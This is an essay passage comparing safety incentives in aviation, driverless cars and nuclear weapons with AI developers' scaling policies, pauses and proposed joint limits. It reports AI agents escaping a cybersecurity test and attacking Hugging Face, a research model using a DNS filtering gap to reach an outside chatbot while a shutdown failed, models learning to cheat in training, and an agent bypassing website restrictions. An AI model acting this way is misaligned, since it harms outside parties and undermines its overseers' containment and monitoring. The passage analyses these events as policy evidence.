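Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, but when American Airlines, a loyal customer, decided to buy hundreds of Airbuses in 2011, Boeing quickly chose to put bigger engines on its old 737 instead. It also promised airlines that their 737 pilots wouldn't need simulator time to fly the new model, and agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did.

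The new engines changed how the aircraft handled in some steep climbs, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down by itself. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Aviation rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, but Boeing had rated this failure as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. Boeing also left the software out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

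The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, contrary to Russell's view, reported in Stellar Moments, that Boeing "bypassed" certification to get the plane to market. But Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the regulator's behalf, and the company didn't fully explain the software. Certification of AI could have the same weakness, because the people who understand a new system best usually work for the company that wants to sell it.

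Russell puts the total cost at about $80 billion, so a $1 billion fix would have been worth it if it lowered the chance of disaster by just 1.25 percentage points. Using a second sensor and telling pilots about the software would have cost far less. Boeing's owners therefore had a strong financial interest in safety. Its managers still got it wrong, partly because the benefits of hurrying came first, with orders arriving from 2011 and the first crash seven years later.

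A delay like that can change the calculation even for someone who estimates the risk correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a safety measure earns $3 billion now and adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a $40 billion loss. The added expected loss is $4 billion, so skipping the measure isn't worthwhile if the loss would come at once. But if the loss would come in seven years, and the company discounts future money by 10% a year, the expected loss is worth only about $2.1 billion today, which is less than the $3 billion gain. An executive who plans to leave in five years may ignore the loss entirely.

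Investigators suspected the software soon after the first crash, and the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. China then grounded the plane within about a day, and the FAA was among the last major regulators to follow. Boeing gave the software a second sensor, and the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. In January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight because somebody hadn't refitted four bolts. Nobody died, but Boeing's enormous losses evidently hadn't fixed its quality problems.

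### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars are probably the best recent case for the view that careless companies fall behind their competitors. In August 2023 California allowed General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo to sell driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

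Cruise's early statements to the press did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. California's motor vehicle department said the company had also withheld this from officials, and suspended its driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. The company later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

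Waymo kept growing, and Fortune reported in November 2026 that its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

That month California also barred Waymo from freeways, after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, including in states that hadn't ordered it to, while its cars kept driving on city streets. It was the company's second such pause of the year. By the end of November, according to Carscoops, it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it couldn't yet fix.

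Waymo's nationwide pause went further than a regulator required, but a selfish company could easily have made the same choice, because a serious freeway crash in Texas would have hurt its business in California. Waymo also knew that California's permit system had penalized Cruise in about three weeks. Without that system Cruise might have kept expanding, since a human driver had started the crash and few people knew about the dragging. Waymo also had a very rich parent company that could afford to wait.

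### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Builders sometimes give safety technology away. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent. The belt worked in any car and didn't make cars faster, so Volvo lost little by sharing it. The United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968, which suggests that the free patent and customer demand hadn't been enough to put them in every car.

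The United States did something similar with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Congress and civilian scientists pushed for the locks after a committee toured bases in Europe in 1960 and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very little guarding them. Some officers objected that a lock might stop a weapon from working in a war. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962, so here too some users didn't adopt the safeguard unprompted.

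In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about them. A Soviet weapon that went off without orders could have killed millions of Americans, and sharing the idea did not make Soviet missiles more powerful. The United States kept the detailed designs secret because they could reveal how its warheads worked or help someone defeat the locks.

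The United States was more cautious with other countries. In the 1990s it declined to help China with such locks, although American and Chinese weapons laboratories held exchanges on securing nuclear material. After 2001 it gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its arsenal, but not the locks. American law and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty restricted what it could share, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American device might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. Another worry was that a government with safer weapons might move them more freely.

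Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who compared these cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, argues that complex safety technology is harder to share. A speech can convey a simple idea, but a complicated device depends on practical knowledge that scientists pass on by working together, which takes time and trust. AI companies could share a list of dangerous behaviours to test for, much as McNaughton shared the idea of the lock. Helping a rival train a safer model would be more like installing the lock in its warhead. The companies would have to see each other's models and methods, and the help might also make the rival's model more capable.

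### When self-interest was enough

Self-interest best promoted safety in these industries when people could see a failure, trace it to the builder and survive it, and when the builder faced consequences before it had beaten more careful rivals by rushing. Cruise's accident met all of these conditions, with a regulator's help. Boeing's crashes were visible and traceable, but the company bore the financial cost years after it had won the orders. At Windscale and Chernobyl, the builders controlled the evidence and blamed their staff.

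AI meets the conditions for some faults and not for others:

| | A model deletes a customer's files | A model copies itself to outside computers | A superintelligence escapes control for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people see it? | Usually | Only if someone is looking | Possibly too late |
| Can they trace it to the developer? | Usually | Sometimes | Perhaps, but to little purpose |
| Can they survive it? | Yes | Probably, with today's models | Perhaps not |
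| Does the developer pay before haste pays off? | Often | Only if it becomes known | No |

For faults like deleted files, AI developers are in much the same position as carmakers, and the engineering framing describes their incentives fairly well. A crashed aircraft carries its maker's name and a flight recorder, but harm is harder to trace to an AI developer that has published its model's weights (the numbers set by training). Anyone can then run or alter a copy, and the victim of an attack may never learn which model the attacker used.

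Governments can supply some of what is missing by requiring developers to report incidents, letting independent investigators see the records, and suspending products quickly enough that a careless company loses money before competition forces its rivals to be careless too. None of this needs a treaty if the companies are all in one country. China could protect its passengers from the 737 MAX by closing its airspace to the American plane, but refusing to buy a dangerous AI system wouldn't protect its people if the system ran in an American data centre. America would have the same problem with a Chinese system.

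Regulators cannot make a disaster survivable after it has happened. Hundreds of other aircraft could still be fixed after the two 737 MAX crashes. If losing control of a superintelligence would be permanent, its builders have to learn from smaller failures in weaker systems. Soviet reactor designers had such warnings in 1975 and 1983, and the Quebec Bridge engineers had one in a steel member that was visibly bending.

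## What AI developers and governments have done when safety cost them speed

AI developers had a warning in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. Over the next few months, OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important training. Anthropic argued in August that it did not need to do the same, although its chief executive later called for the whole industry to slow down.

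Decisions made when safety slows development are better evidence about the two framings than anything companies say about their values. Taking a precaution whatever rivals do fits the engineering framing, while dropping it when a rival moves ahead treats it as a concession, as in arms control. Companies' written safety policies are also useful evidence because they sometimes state in advance which precautions depend on what other developers do.

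### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, for models with more dangerous abilities. Under the original commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. A revision in October 2024 kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

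The sentence making the promise doesn't mention rivals, but *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect in July 2026 separates what the company expects to achieve "regardless of what any other company does" from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

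Anthropic has therefore divided its own list into an unconditional part and an industry-wide part, much as the developer with three months of work left could. The unconditional part includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, central records of AI development that an AI searches for suspicious behaviour, and regular public reports on risk. The industry-wide part is much more demanding. For example, before using AI that can automate AI research, a developer should have a strong argument that top-tier governments couldn't steal it and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe.

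The recommended protection against theft depends on what rivals do. Developers should defend against the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, so companies and countries that joined such a regime would no longer have to guard against theft by each other. A bridge engineer, by contrast, can't use an agreement to reduce the flood a bridge must withstand.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a single developer can't control the total risk. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This is close to Polborn's result that the least careful builder sets everyone's level of care. Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't happened yet, so it loosened the promise because of a forecast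 about its rivals.

Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons when it announced the change. Its models had passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish. Governments had also moved slowly. And some of the safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to put in place alone, since a RAND report describes the highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

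That last reason matters most for the two framings. If Anthropic had kept its promise and been unable to meet the standard, it would have had to stop building more powerful models, perhaps for years. But it had been able to put its existing weapons safeguards in place alone and at a reasonable cost. So it kept its restraint in how it builds models, but made refraining from building them depend on others. The race models support a similar division, because a developer can benefit from building carefully even when a rival is careless, but rarely benefits from not building.

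Critics saw a retreat. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the company as "basically giving up on hard commitments". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". An engineer who thought an unsafe model didn't work would find competition a strange reason to keep building one.

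### When Anthropic would still wait

An appendix to the policy lists what Anthropic will do in three situations:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
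| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model would count as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI were advancing twice as fast as before, plausibly because AI was doing the research.

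In the first situation Anthropic would spend a lead on safety, as Aschenbrenner wants the United States to do, and the commitment would end when the lead did. The second is a stag hunt, in which Anthropic holds back if everyone else does. It would need a lot of confidence in its rivals. If five competitors had such models, and Anthropic was 95% sure that each was careful, then assuming they behaved independently, it would be only about 77% sure that all of them were.

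The table doesn't cover a highly capable developer with a careless rival close behind. If a six-week lead doesn't count as significant, these rules don't commit a company in that position to wait. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix leaves out, but it doesn't promise to.

### The conditions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, the highest called Critical. A model at that level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk doesn't rise. OpenAI promises in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to acknowledge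 any such adjustment publicly.

How reasonable this is depends on the danger. If anyone can use a rival's model to learn how to make a biological weapon, people who want that help will go to the rival, so OpenAI's filters will stop very few of them and relaxing the filters adds little risk. A model that might escape is different, because each careless developer adds to the chance of an escape. A strict reading of the condition about overall risk could let OpenAI relax its filters in response to a rival, but not its containment.

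Google DeepMind sets a broader condition in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, warning that its adoption of some safeguards may depend on what other developers do. It recommends these safeguards to the whole industry because they do society little good if only one developer adopts them. All three companies have therefore written some version of the arms control framing into their policies, though only Anthropic has detailed which rivals' actions would make it wait.

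### OpenAI's August pause

Despite what the policies suggest, OpenAI did not wait for its rivals or even look at what they were doing.

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work piece by piece. The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused staff access to a model built for long tasks because it failed in new ways that earlier tests hadn't caught.

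On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra. A model at this level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

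OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, which is also how models learn to cheat. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs.

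OpenAI used the time to separate risky work from the internet and to extend its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches.

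OpenAI didn't wait for a rival to act first. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated OpenAI's decision as a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more openly cautious company. Anthropic may have been right that its systems had no fault serious enough to justify stopping, and in that case an engineer would also have continued. Outsiders couldn't easily judge whether it was right, because neither company has a measurable limit like the ones for reactors.

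OpenAI had also promised something similar. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that its framework committed it to pausing development at the Critical level so that it could work out further safeguards. The promise therefore had some effect when keeping it slowed OpenAI down. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework as its models approached the thresholds in it, so the same promise may not be in place next time.

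The pause didn't keep Astra off the market for long. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. By 11 September, GPT-6 Astra was on sale and so popular that OpenAI was short of computing power. This looks like engineering repair, in which a company finds a fault, works on it and ships the product.

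### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model was trying to answer a question inside a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

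OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, until 1 October. ChatGPT users were not affected. The company abandoned the training run that had produced the escape and planned a new one with more alignment work. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the training had already penalised this sort of escape. OpenAI therefore couldn't assume that another penalty would prevent it.

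During the pause OpenAI also delayed a new version of Astra, GPT-6.1. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence, so in this case improving the product conflicted with making it safer. A later version, GPT-6.2, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that the extra work helped.

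OpenAI has since cut off its frontier training from the live internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. Its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A comparable halt on 20 September took more than two and a half hours. The company now also reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

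OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It described full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of ability makes AI more complex in unplanned ways, and a rigorous safety case is harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI is thus adopting the procedures of reliability engineering while conceding much of Byrnes's point that the knowledge those procedures depend on is missing.

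Again, no rival had to pause first, though Amodei had called for a slowdown earlier in the month and Altman had backed him. 北京商报 also reports that Anthropic found three escapes in a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and paused non-essential training. If the report is right, Anthropic also accepted delays, though it didn't call them a pause.

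### Publicity, law and a shortage of chips

A company can stop dangerous work for reasons that have little to do with concern for safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, named markets, liability and regulation as the usual incentives for making products safe. They expected these incentives to be weaker for AI, partly because customers can't judge how safe a complicated model is. When an AI agent attacks another company, customers learn something about how safe it is.

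OpenAI faced considerable legal risk. The Hugging Face attack led to a Senate investigation, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were heading for stock market listings, which give investors a reason to ask about lawsuits. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far less than the cost of stopping frontier training, but European law allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. OpenAI (2026) says parts of its Preparedness Framework go beyond what the law requires, so regulation probably doesn't explain everything it did.

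Fear of liability should produce the strongest reaction when someone outside the company is harmed. That fits the response to Hugging Face. It fits less well with the slowdown over Astra, which OpenAI began before the model had hurt anyone, or with the September pause, which followed an escape that apparently did no damage. By then, though, senators were watching, and even a harmless escape could have become a scandal if news of it had leaked.

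Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points to a shortage of computing power as another possible motive. Heavy use of Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of chips gives up less by training more slowly, which may have made the September pause easier. But the shortage can't explain the August pause, which came before customers had Astra, and the new monitoring used more computing power.

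Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Former researchers' warnings had spread widely and employees had resigned, so OpenAI had reason to want to look responsible. But it also published embarrassing details, including the failure of its shutdown system. Its openness was limited, though. One of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and OpenAI didn't tell the authorities until September.

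The engineering framing relies on builders' self-interest, so selfish motives wouldn't refute it. OpenAI didn't make its pauses depend on its rivals, which is what matters here. Escapes also seem to have moved out of what Dafoe calls the residual, because once agents are breaking into other people's computers, regulators and customers notice, and a company has commercial reasons to fix the fault.

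The pauses are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if waiting meant losing. They lasted two weeks and 11 days, and a developer with a rival six weeks behind could lose those 25 days and still be about two and a half weeks ahead. OpenAI kept some work on hold for longer, and its post of 18 August describes "great cost and delays to frontier research", but nobody has reported that OpenAI gave up first place.

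### Why companies that stopped alone want a joint limit

At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, proposed slowing frontier AI development through "collective action among frontier labs" and government measures to monitor and coordinate it.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. The Next Web reported that they wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

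OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next tokens in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ. Its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. Better prediction lowers perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for models.

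Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is especially awkward for OpenAI because a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its agents through reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had paused in August over safety concerns.

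Limits on what is easy to measure can shift competition to something more dangerous, a problem arms control negotiators have met before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, which satellites could count. Both then put more warheads on each missile.

A company that wants safety for its own sake still has good reasons to ask for a joint limit. Pausing alone does nothing to stop an AI from escaping a competitor's data centre. A company can also end a pause once it has closed the gap in its filters, but a limit on ability may last until somebody solves a research problem with no known deadline. A developer rarely benefits from holding back like this alone. Companies are therefore fairly consistent when they repair faults on their own but want others to join them before they stop development.

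Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also be protecting their profits. TechSpot reports that the two companies' support for a slowdown has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. It also reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, told developers who can't control their systems to shut down. This is a blunt version of the engineering view, since it makes no exception for developers whose rivals carry on.

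A shared limit doesn't obviously favour the leader, however. If it held for three months, a rival six weeks behind would have time to catch up, and the two would be level when the limit rose. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes the fewest precautions when a rival is level with it. Altman and Brockman's condition might prevent this, because the first company to show adequate safeguards could go ahead before the others. But the plan needs an outside judge. If each company judged its own safeguards, the least worried would pass first, which is the unilateralist's curse again.

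Askell and colleagues list conditions that help companies cooperate, including trust and a small loss for any company that holds back when the others don't. By that reasoning, it would be sensible to begin with a modest limit that companies would lose little by respecting. Kaplan's figures are a useful start because they give OpenAI something to check. They are also an example of Schelling's idea of arms control without a treaty.

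Taken literally, Altman and Brockman's remark about never building superintelligence would be a much stronger commitment than a joint limit, because it has no exception for a rival that refuses to stop. OpenAI has not yet faced that choice, and 25 days of pauses are weak evidence of what it would do.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

President Trump has shown little interest in a joint slowdown. In September 2026, as the companies were asking for one, he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report of 14 September for these remarks. The Times summarized his view in the headline as the belief that a smart president is all it takes to control AI. He treats speed as the source of security, as in an arms race, but does not offer the terms for holding back that arms control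 would require.

Some American companies have encouraged him. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called in August for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Anthropic blames the political climate for part of its own retreat, since it had hoped governments would help with the safeguards it couldn't provide alone.

Lawmakers elsewhere have regulated AI safety more like the safety of ordinary products. California, New York and the European Union have moved to make leading developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, without waiting for China to do the same. These rules mostly require disclosure and orderly procedures. Complying takes developers some time, but none of the rules sets a maximum chance of disaster or stops a company from building a more capable model.

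Chinese leaders often describe safety in engineering terms. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and in the same speech he called for China to master advanced chips and other core technologies. The vice-premier Ding Xuexiang has compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. Leaders who want AI to be reliable may still want to develop it quickly, so the speeches give little indication of whether China would accept a delay that left America ahead.

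The two governments have agreed on a narrower point. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to give up a system it wanted or admit inspectors. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule under pressure, and point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating a retaliatory launch. A weaker country that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might want a similar system, even if it knew the machine could make a mistake.
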